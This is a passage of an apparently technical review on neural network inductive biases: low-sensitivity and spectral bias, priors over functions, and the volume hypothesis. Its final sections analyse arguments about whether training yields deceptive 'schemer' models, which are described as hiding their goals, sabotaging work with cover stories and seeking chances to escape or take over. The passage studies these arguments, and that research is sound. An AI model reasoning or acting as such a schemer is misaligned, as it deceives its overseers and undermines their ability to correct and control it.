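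They also tested how transformers fill in missing data by drawing random functions of 10 bits and training on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions given by the trained transformers' answers on all 1,024 inputs were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small. New transformers trained on these completed functions reached flatter minima than those trained on the originals. This supports the explanation that low sensitivity comes with flat minima, but a theorem about the shape of the loss does not prove that training finds the flat regions. The theory also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models are decoders, in which positions cannot attend to later ones.

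Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that the average hides something important. They count how many inputs have each sensitivity, and prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0, where N is the number of bits, D the width and L the number of layers. A parity has no such inputs, and neither does copying the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1. The theorem therefore rules out both for long enough inputs. It does not rule out majority, where most inputs have sensitivity 0.

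Kövér and colleagues argue that the preference for low-sensitivity functions must come from the transformer itself, not from such functions being more common, because a Boolean function picked uniformly at random has an input of sensitivity 0 with a probability of only about 63%.

The guarantee may apply only to very long inputs. For a transformer with width 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives about N^59. That exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 535, so the guarantee cannot apply to shorter strings. In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. They also prove a stricter limit for layer normalisation with a small positive constant in the denominator, which implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. No such transformer can compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence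 across all lengths. This excludes even majority, which transformers learn well at moderate lengths. The theorems explain the direction of the bias better than they predict what a transformer will fail to learn in practice.

### Parities of a few bits

Transformers do learn some parities. In a sparse parity, only k of the n bits matter, and the network has to discover which ones. With n = 40 and k = 4, the average sensitivity is 4, compared with 40 for the parity of all the bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 examples of each. Transformers generalised well on the sparse parity and failed on the full one. LSTMs generalised well on the full parity, but on the sparse one they fitted the training data perfectly and did little better than chance on new strings. Transformers learned the sparse parity perfectly even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were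 wrong.

A function with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. The majority function on 25 bits has an average sensitivity of about 4.03, almost the same as the parity of four bits. Each of the 25 bits agrees with the majority 58% of the time, so a network can improve by learning to use one bit after another. With parity, any three of the four bits predict the answer no better than chance, so a network hardly improves until it uses all four.

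Finding the bits is therefore close to a blind search. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a result that gradient-based methods need n^Ω(k) steps, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. There are 91,390 ways to choose k = 4 bits from n = 40, and about 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well in the larger case.

Transformers also need more data than the problem requires. For 4 bits out of 40, 2,500 examples and fewer than 10,000 training steps could be enough, but with 1,000 examples every run overfitted. A program that tried every set of four bits would need only about 30 examples, because a wrong set has about a one in a billion chance of matching 30 random labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success here. When they let the length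 of the strings vary, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well.

### When the inputs are noisy

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the training inputs but kept the original labels. They then used clean inputs to test whether the networks had learned the true function.

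The median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs on majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50. Transformers also learned a parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs. But they typically failed on functions that assign a random output to each combination of a few relevant bits, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was nearly as high as possible.

The AND of three bits shows how this can happen. Suppose noise flips each bit with probability 25%. If the noisy string is 111, the original was also 111 with probability only 0.75³, or about 42%, so the best guess is 0, as it is for every other string. The most accurate function on noisy data is therefore a constant, with sensitivity 0 instead of 0.75. Parities, and majorities of an odd number of bits, are special because the true function remains the best guess under noise.

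Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to the transformers' bias combined with the lower sensitivity of the best guess from noisy data. The bias may matter less than this suggests, because in the AND example any learner that minimises the error on enough noisy data will learn the constant function, whatever its bias. The bias can decide the outcome only when several functions fit the noisy data about equally well. LSTMs also failed, but they did so by overfitting.

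### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Changing either number by less than the modulus changes the answer. Modulo 2, the sum of two bits is their parity.

Teney and colleagues used a task that separates frequency from description length. The network received a list of integers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether their sum modulo M fell in the lower half of the range from 0 to M − 1. As the sum grows, the correct answer switches back and forth with period M, so a smaller M means a higher frequency, but the rule is equally short for every M. ReLU networks could fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. If they had preferred short descriptions, all three versions should have been about equally easy.

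Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant. Higher-frequency targets required a larger constant. Some activation functions failed whatever the constant, so a bias towards the right frequency helps but does not guarantee generalisation.

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. A network usually receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 3 is next to 4. It can fit the training set with a lookup table, which is no help with new pairs. To generalise, it can place each number a on a circle at the angle α = 2πa/M, and likewise b at the angle β. The sum modulo M then corresponds to the angle α + β, which the network can compute from

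cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These are smooth functions of the four coordinates, with no rapid oscillation. The delay probably occurs because memorising each sum lowers the loss immediately, whereas the circle helps only once most numbers are in the right place. By then the training loss is almost zero, so the network may need some other pressure, such as weight decay, to keep changing. Vasudeva and colleagues propose sensitivity as a progress measure for grokking, meaning a quantity that can reveal changes in a network before its test accuracy improves.

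### Frequency depends on the representation

Modular addition changes abruptly as a function of the symbols but smoothly as a function of the points on the circle. The encoding of bits can also change a function's sensitivity. Suppose we replace a string x_1, …, x_n by its running parities, so that y_i is the parity of the first i bits. This loses no information, because x_1 = y_1 and each later x_i is the parity of y_(i-1) and y_i. But the parity of the whole string is now y_n, so its sensitivity falls from n to 1. Copying x_2 becomes harder, since its sensitivity rises from 1 to 2.

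Description length hardly depends on how the inputs are represented, because a program for the new representation needs only a few extra lines to convert the running parities back into the original bits. Frequency does depend on the representation, so the claim that "networks prefer low frequencies" is incomplete until we specify the inputs.

Writing out intermediate steps changes the representation in this way. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the running parities one at a time. Each step combines the previous result with one new bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2 however long the string is. The trained transformers were no longer fragile, even with strings of around 300 bits. An LSTM can keep the running parity in its memory, which helps explain why it learns the full parity easily.

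A network that learns features changes the representation of its input, so a function that is high-frequency in pixels or tokens can become low-frequency for the later layers. Rahaman and colleagues showed the same effect for curves in their flower experiments, but they chose the shape of the data themselves.

This matters when two functions fit the same data, as in another experiment by Teney and colleagues. They placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits and made the training labels proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour, which is a linear function of the pixels. Those with a moderately weaker bias relied more on the digit. But for a network that had already learned to recognise digits, the digit's value could be as simple a function of its features as the colour. We would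 have to measure frequency in those features instead of in the pixels to predict which of the two it would learn.

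## How much of parameter space a function occupies

The order in which a network learns frequencies can affect where training ends up, but we can't infer from it how probable each end point is. One way to study this is to start with untrained networks whose parameters are random. If many parameter settings give the same function, a random draw will often produce it, and perhaps training will too.

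### The prior over functions

The prior over functions is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a given function. It depends on the architecture and on how we draw the parameters, but not on any data. A model with two parameters is enough to show that it can be lopsided:

f(x) = abx

Suppose we draw a and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The model computes a straight line through the origin with slope ab. The chance of hitting any one slope exactly is zero, so we allow a tolerance of 0.01. The probability that ab lies within s of zero is s(1 − ln s), which is 0.056 for s = 0.01. The probability that ab lies within 0.01 of 0.5 is only 0.007. The flat function is therefore about eight times as likely, because the slope is near zero whenever either parameter is. A slope near 0.5 requires b to be close to 0.5/a, which is outside the allowed range when |a| is less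 than 0.5.

The same lines can also be written as f(x) = cx, with c uniform between −1 and 1. The flat line and the line with slope 0.5 then each have a probability of 0.01, so the preference for the flat line disappears. The preference is much stronger with three factors, f(x) = abcx, where the flat line has a probability of 0.16 and the line with slope 0.5 has a probability of 0.0024, a ratio of 67. All three models can compute the same functions and differ only in how their parameters map to those functions.

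### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated this prior for a network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. They drew random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. The 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express nearly all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions.

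Some functions came up again and again. The r-th most common one had a probability close to

1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

so the most common function accounted for about 1% of all draws. Changing the distribution of the parameters hardly affected the curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show at most ten of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

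The common functions were simple. Their tables of outputs compressed well, and probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures related to sensitivity. To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues invoke a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(q − pK(f))

Here K(f) approximates the description length of f, and p and q are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. With p = 1, ten more bits of description lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000. The idea behind the bound is that at most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so ten bits are enough to single one of them out once we know the architecture. A probable function therefore has a short description if the architecture is easy to describe.

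The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but simple functions can be rare too. For example, sin(1000x) is simple but presumably rare among random ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also does not prove that a given architecture has any bias.

A simple function can be far more probable than any particular complex function even if simple functions as a group are no more probable than complex ones. If each extra bit of description halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions, every level of complexity has the same total probability. By the fitted formula, the million most common functions together make up only about 16% of draws.

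A prior like this helps a network generalise when the true function is simple, and a PAC-Bayes theorem (a type of guarantee about error on new data) puts a number on the benefit. Take m training examples, and let P_fit be the probability that a random network gets them all right. If we draw networks from the prior and keep those that fit, their expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P_fit) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

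with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a random network fits 1,000 examples with a probability of 10^−50. That sounds hopeless, yet with δ = 0.05 the theorem limits the error to 12%. With random binary labels, P_fit would be about 2^−1000 and the limit 51%, which is useless. In the experiments, too, the small Boolean network generalised poorly when the target was complex.

The theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples the zero-error region "close to uniformly".

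### The preferred complexity of an architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues extended the study of random networks to functions with real-valued inputs and to many more architectures. They computed the average frequency of the output, weighted by amplitude, for networks with two inputs. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights.

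ReLU networks tolerate large weights because max(0, 10u) equals 10 max(0, u). Multiplying all the weights and biases in a layer by ten makes the layer's output ten times larger without changing its shape. But tanh(10u) is a much more abrupt step than tanh(u).

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a preferred complexity, which need not be low. The table shows what moved it.

| Preferred complexity | Components |
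|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU-like activations, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections |
| Unchanged | Width, size of the biases |
| Higher | Other activations, large weights, depth, multiplying internal values together (as attention does) |

Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels, whatever the depth. This effect is stronger than in the kernel calculations, where an unscaled residual connection helped little at 100 layers. The difference may come from depth, because most of the networks in *Neural Redshift* were small.

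As a counterexample, Teney and colleagues built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, with the amplitudes and phases as its parameters. With random parameters, the network produces functions that have a flat spectrum and look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless on new data. So gradient descent is not enough for generalisation if the architecture does not favour simple functions.

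They also generated 100 tokens from each of 1,000 untrained GPT-2 models, always taking the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Switching to ReLU activations made them more compressible, while tanh or sine made them less so. Always taking the top token may exaggerate the compressibility, because it makes even trained models produce repetitive text.

The complexity of a network's function before training correlated with its complexity after training. Teney and colleagues tested whether this happens because training preserves the initial function. They started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and the trained function was not complex. They infer that the architecture shapes both the initial and the trained function. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Xu, Zhang and Xiao, in which a network with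 very large initial weights kept its initial fluctuations. The two results are compatible if weights that large also bias the network towards more complex functions.

### The volume hypothesis

Training data rule out most functions. If we remove these from the prior and rescale the rest, each function f that fits the data has probability P(f)/P_fit, which is its Bayesian posterior probability. Roughly, the volume hypothesis is that training favours functions in proportion to this posterior. If so, the architecture would explain most of generalisation, and the optimizer would only have to find a network that fits.

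*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this by training standard networks many times and comparing how often they reach each function to that function's posterior probability. It reports a strong correlation, even among the few functions that dominate the posterior, and concludes that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. It also reports second-order differences between optimizers and the Bayesian prediction. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation used to estimate the posterior probabilities requires infinitely wide networks. Even with a strong correlation, training could make a particular function ten times as likely as its volume alone would suggest.

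Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws parameters θ from a density proportional to

ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the initial distribution and L the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent does not move all parameters towards the minimum at the same rate. Take the loss 50u² + ½v², and draw u and v from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In the Bayesian posterior, u has a standard deviation of 0.10 and v of 0.71, so the steep direction is about 7 times as narrow. Gradient descent shrinks u by exp(−100t) and v by exp(−t). At t = 1, the steep direction is already 10^43 times as narrow. Evenly spread random noise would eventually restore the Bayesian result, but the noise in SGD is stronger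 in steep directions.

A weaker version concerns only whole regions of low loss. Training may distribute networks unevenly within a region, as long as its chance of ending up in the region is proportional to the region's volume. The weakest version compares two such regions A and B through the identity

log(P_A/P_B) = log(V_A/V_B) + log(D_A/D_B)

where P is the probability that training ends in the region, V is the region's probability under the initial distribution, and D is the factor by which training has raised its average density. The hypothesis is that the volume term outweighs the density term. At the start of training this is trivially true, because D is 1 everywhere.

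By the end of training, this is much less obvious. Training routinely reaches losses that random sampling would practically never find, so it must raise the probability density in low-loss regions by enormous factors. Even a small relative difference between these factors could outweigh a large difference in volume, so volume alone cannot show which behaviour training is more likely to produce. Scherlis and Belrose suggest also measuring the volume of the initial parameters from which training leads to a given final behaviour, but leave this to future work.

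They also propose that volume might explain why Adam often generalises worse than plain SGD. Adaptive optimizers partly undo the uneven map from parameters to functions, so simple functions would lose some of their advantage. This is speculative, but it fits the digit experiment, in which a curvature-based optimizer reached lower test accuracy.

### Guessing until the network fits

The most direct test is to train without an optimizer. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call Guess and Check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats this until the network classifies all its training images correctly. One fit is more likely to be found than another only if it occupies more of the sampled volume. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10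 images from 2 to 32 training examples. The network was large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images.

The guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, but only when compared at similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues say in slides on the work that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

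Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to how SGD had started. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs. As soon as a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is already tiny, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. With the smaller initial weights that people normally use, SGD keeps improving. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

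| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because it doesn't change which class a ReLU network picks. Starting SGD from networks found by guessing improved accuracy in almost every case.

This is strong evidence that SGD adds its own bias in this setting. But a function picked at random from all those that fit 16 images would classify about 50% of new images correctly, so the prior raises accuracy from 50% to 83% and SGD accounts for the rest of the improvement.

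SGD keeps reducing the loss after it has fitted every training example, while guessing stops at the first fit. SGD's higher accuracy could therefore come from its lower loss, which a Bayesian sampler that took the loss into account would also favour. To test this, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data. Its losses, rescaled to remove the effect of weight size, were in the same range as those of the guessed networks, and at equal loss SGD was still more accurate.

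Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and either worse or no better with SGD, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the effect of depth. They limit the conclusion about depth to very small training sets.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves results for matrix factorisation, where a model multiplies several matrices together. Guess and Check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied. The volume hypothesis therefore fails when width is large compared to depth and holds when depth is large compared to width. The model abx is about the smallest such product, and an extra factor strengthened the preference for the flat line there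 too. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither result is a general rule.

### Random sampling with more data

For a function that answers at random, each extra two-class example halves the chance of fitting them all, so random guessing is impractical for more than a few dozen images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) handled 600 images from ten classes using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a system's states at each energy. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it.

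The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g(A, Q) of the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It accepts a move to a setting with accuracies A′ and Q′ with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

so it readily moves towards rare combinations. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the algorithm switches to smaller updates and continues. In the end, g is correct up to a constant factor, even for settings so rare that guessing would never find them.

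Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image, and compared it with the accuracy of gradient descent. The table shows results for the smallest of their three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by the error of gradient descent.

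| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

On MNIST, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to under 14. It was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in every architecture on both datasets, though in some cases it grew between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and colleagues, who used far more data and found that networks in the largest regions of low loss often generalise as well as networks trained with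 SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found very high test accuracy in the largest regions, for a small network that learned a spiral pattern.

The two methods look closer when compared by the gap in their accuracy than by the ratio of their errors, because the gap has less room to be large as both approach 100%. On MNIST the gap narrowed with more training images, but the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST both the gap and the ratio fell. The experiment therefore supports a growing role for the architecture more clearly on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, and 600 images is still a tiny training set.

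Pakman and colleagues also object that "networks that generalise occupy a large volume" cannot be a basic fact about an architecture, because whether a network generalises depends on the test data. The basic fact would be that simple functions occupy a large volume, which helps a network generalise only when the true function is simple.

### The local volume of a trained network

All these methods are limited to small networks or small datasets. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a trained network and estimate how much parameter space around it gives nearly the same behaviour. They measure the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to the possible outputs. A divergence of 0.01 nats, their usual limit, means roughly that the altered network gives the original's outputs 1% less probability on average.

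The method starts at the trained parameters, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. It repeats this for many directions. With n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n, just as the area of a shape around a point is proportional to the average squared distance to its edge. Moving in some directions never changes the network's behaviour, for example when a weight is attached to a pixel that is always blank, so the unweighted volume would be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability density under the initial distribution. The local volume is then the probability that parameters drawn from that distribution land in this neighbourhood.

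For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put this probability at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. Minus the logarithm of the local volume is also a description length, the number of bits that it takes to specify the network's behaviour to someone who knows the initial distribution. For Pythia this comes to about 1.2 billion bits. Storing 31 million parameters at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion. Trained weights that lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution could explain the excess, but so could an estimate of the volume that is too low.

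The estimate is likely to be too low. For example, a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from the centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half has 100^500, or 10^1000, times the volume of a ball with radius 1. But a random direction has a component along every axis, including the short ones, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.4. A typical sample therefore gives a ratio of 1.4^1000, or about 10^150, which is 850 orders of magnitude too small. The average over all directions would be right, but almost all of it comes from directions so rare that sampling never finds them. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so the result can be treated as a lower bound on the volume.

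To raise the bound, Scherlis and Belrose favour directions that seem flat, then correct for this bias. They identify these directions using Adam's running average of each parameter's squared gradient. This method gave larger, and so more accurate, volumes for all three kinds of network they tested, but they do not know how far the estimates still are from the true volumes.

The local volume of Pythia shrank throughout training, as we would expect if the network was learning more. To study generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted its normal training data but did worse on new images than an ordinary network, and it ended up with a smaller local volume. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where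 both networks performed well. Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images began to diverge from its errors on the poisoned set.

This agrees with the volume hypothesis, and with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that high frequencies disappear first when a trained network is perturbed. But the poisoned network had to learn an additional task, which takes information whether or not it harms generalisation. Ordinary overfitting might have a smaller effect on volume. The comparison is also between two lower bounds, and the estimator could underestimate one volume more than the other. Scherlis and Belrose hope that better estimators will eventually help detect hidden behaviour such as backdoors or scheming.

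Local volume also covers only one neighbourhood, while the prior adds up every region that computes the same function. For instance, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer gives about 10^2568 equivalent networks. Those 2,568 zeros are negligible next to 360 million, but other regions may also compute the same function, and nobody knows how to count them.

### The local learning coefficient

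A related measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value. As c approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of u² with a single parameter, the region has a width of 2√c, so λ = 1/2. For u⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ = 1/4. With N parameters and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, λ = N/2. A lower value means that the data constrain the parameters less, so researchers use λ as a measure of a network's complexity.

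The model abx shows how the learning coefficient λ and local volume differ. Let the loss be the squared error in the slope. For a target slope of 0.5, V(c) is proportional to √c, so λ = 1/2, half of what two fully constrained parameters would give. For a target slope of 0, the volume is √c(1 − ln √c), and λ is again 1/2 because the logarithm does not affect the exponent. The two functions are therefore equally complex by the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. Local volume measures how large the volume is at a given tolerance, and at 0.01 it is eight times as large for the flat function.

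Local volume is also quicker to estimate. The usual estimators of λ run noisy gradient descent for many passes through the data. Scherlis and Belrose's method needs only a modest number of directions and can be applied to networks that are far from a minimum.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the KL limit, the local volume of Pythia changed with an exponent of about n/2, as if every direction curved upwards. Measured learning coefficients are generally lower. They suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from weighting by the initial distribution. Their sampling might also produce it. For the model abx with a slope of 0.5, the region of low loss is a narrow strip. Almost every direction leaves the strip after a distance r proportional to √c, so the sampled r² is proportional to c, and the exponent appears to be 1. The correct exponent, 1/2, depends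 on the few directions that run along the strip.

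## The arguments that deceptive models are unlikely

A deceptive model, also called a schemer, behaves well in training so that it can later pursue a different goal. Its outputs in training can be identical to an honest model's. Both models then have the same loss, and which one training produces depends on its inductive biases. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that training could plausibly produce schemers. Two replies to him rely on the ensemble view of residual networks and on spectral bias.

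### The counting argument

Carlsmith considers a model that pursues goals coherently and understands how people are training it. Suppose training rewards the model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training pushes it to optimise. It might score well because it wants those coins, because it wants something that goes closely together with them, or because it wants the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A deceptive model could instead want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since any of these could give it a reason to perform well now and gain power later. Carlsmith states the argument roughly as follows:

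1. Non-deceptive models need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Deceptive models can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more deceptive models than non-deceptive ones perform well in training.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a deceptive model.

The second premise holds only if deception is a good strategy. Performing well would have to protect the model's goal from further training, and the model would need a good enough chance of gaining power afterwards. Carlsmith is unsure about both conditions.

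Carlsmith calls the step from 3 to 4 the "strict" counting argument and does not rely on it, because it treats gradient descent as a random draw from a list of models. Suppose there are 2^100 deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps can overcome that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up deceptive, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. He puts the probability of deception at about 25% for a coherent, somewhat better than human-level model trained with human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks.

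### What the count leaves out

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, put the probability that deception emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They show that the counting argument for deception would also predict that networks always overfit. For a network that adds two four-digit numbers, there are 100 million possible inputs and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit a training set of 992 sums. Nearly all of these give wrong answers on new inputs, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

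The parody treats all functions as equally likely, but experiments with random networks have found that some are far more common than others. *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show that probabilities depend on how we sample. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. The models abx and cx gave the same straight lines different probabilities for the same reason.

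Carlsmith replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting can still be reasonable when we know little else. If Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. That guess should not change much if we learn that Bob once played golf even though the town has more cinemas than golf courses. To transfer the lesson from overfitting to deception, we would need to know which property makes training avoid overfitting and show that deceptive models lack it. Shallow computation and low frequency are two candidates for that property.

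### Pope's argument from depth

In a response to Carlsmith's report, Quintin Pope argued that we should count parameter settings instead of goals. His premise is that every additional computation constrains a network's parameters, because some of them have to carry it out. An honest model works out how to do well at a task and then does it, while a deceptive model also has to hold some goal x and infer from x that it should do well in training.

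The counting argument relies on there being many possible values of x. Pope replies that the circuits needed to hold x and reason from it use up more parameter space than the variety of goals adds. He compares this to an image generator that first draws a llama internally, deletes it, and then draws the requested picture. There are many possible llamas, but even more networks have early layers that do nothing in particular, so we don't expect generators to work this way.

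We can put this in bits. If a circuit fixes c bits of the parameters, only a fraction 2^(−c) of all settings contain it. If any of N goals would serve, the total is N times as large. The variety of goals therefore outweighs the cost of the circuit only if

log₂ N > c

With Carlsmith's illustrative ratio of 2^100, a circuit that fixes more than 100 bits is enough to reverse the count. A circuit that reasons from a goal to a plan would probably fix many more, so Pope's premise is plausible if the deceptive model has to add the whole circuit. But Carlsmith's argument is about models that already plan towards goals in their ordinary tasks. Such a model has most of this machinery, and becoming deceptive might only require a different goal.

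Pope argues that networks are biased toward shallow computations over deep ones. Suppose a task can be solved either by one chain of steps or by two independent chains of half the length, with the same total number of parameters. The two short chains can sit at different depths relative to each other, while the steps of the long chain have to stay in order, so more parameter settings implement the two short chains. Pope cites experiments by Veit and colleagues as consistent with this bias.

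For example, in a residual network with 12 layers where each step occupies one layer, a chain of six steps can be placed in C(12, 6) = 924 ways, while two chains of three steps each can be placed in C(12, 3)² = 48,400 ways.

| Arrangement of six steps | Placements | Gain over one chain |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of six | 924 | – |
| Two chains of three | 48,400 | 5.7 bits |
| Three chains of two | 287,496 | 8.3 bits |
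| Six independent steps | 2,985,984 | 11.7 bits |

Pope is right about the direction, but the effect is small. A gain of 5.7 bits makes the parallel solution 52 times as common, which would matter if the two solutions were otherwise identical. But the advantage disappears if the parallel solution fixes six more bits of the parameters, which is less than 1% of a 1,000-bit circuit. Adding layers doesn't help much. Splitting a chain into two equal halves always gains less than two bits per step, and for 20 steps in 100 layers it gains 19 bits.

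Training might be biased toward short chains more strongly than this count implies, because short paths carry most of the gradient, but the size of any such bias is unknown.

### Whether deception needs a longer chain

Belrose and Pope apply the depth argument to deception. They claim that modern networks are ensembles of shallower ones, and that deception seems to require chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to implement in shallow networks. The evidence for the ensemble view is mixed, and the argument also depends on how many steps deception adds and whether they have to come in sequence.

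Carlsmith lists the extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do. It has to infer from its goal that it should do well in training, and check whether it has a real opportunity to escape or take over, while people may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it also needs cover stories. Carlsmith estimates how much computation the initial inference would take in a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 serial steps per input. If the inference takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of those available. A network this deep could easily fit them in, so the question is whether training would select against so little extra computation.

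Some of this reasoning may not lengthen the chain. The network could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of deriving it for every input, although Carlsmith notes that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal behind it. The network could also check for opportunities in parallel with its work on the task. Pope's own count would favour that arrangement over making the task wait for the check. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread a long chain over many passes.

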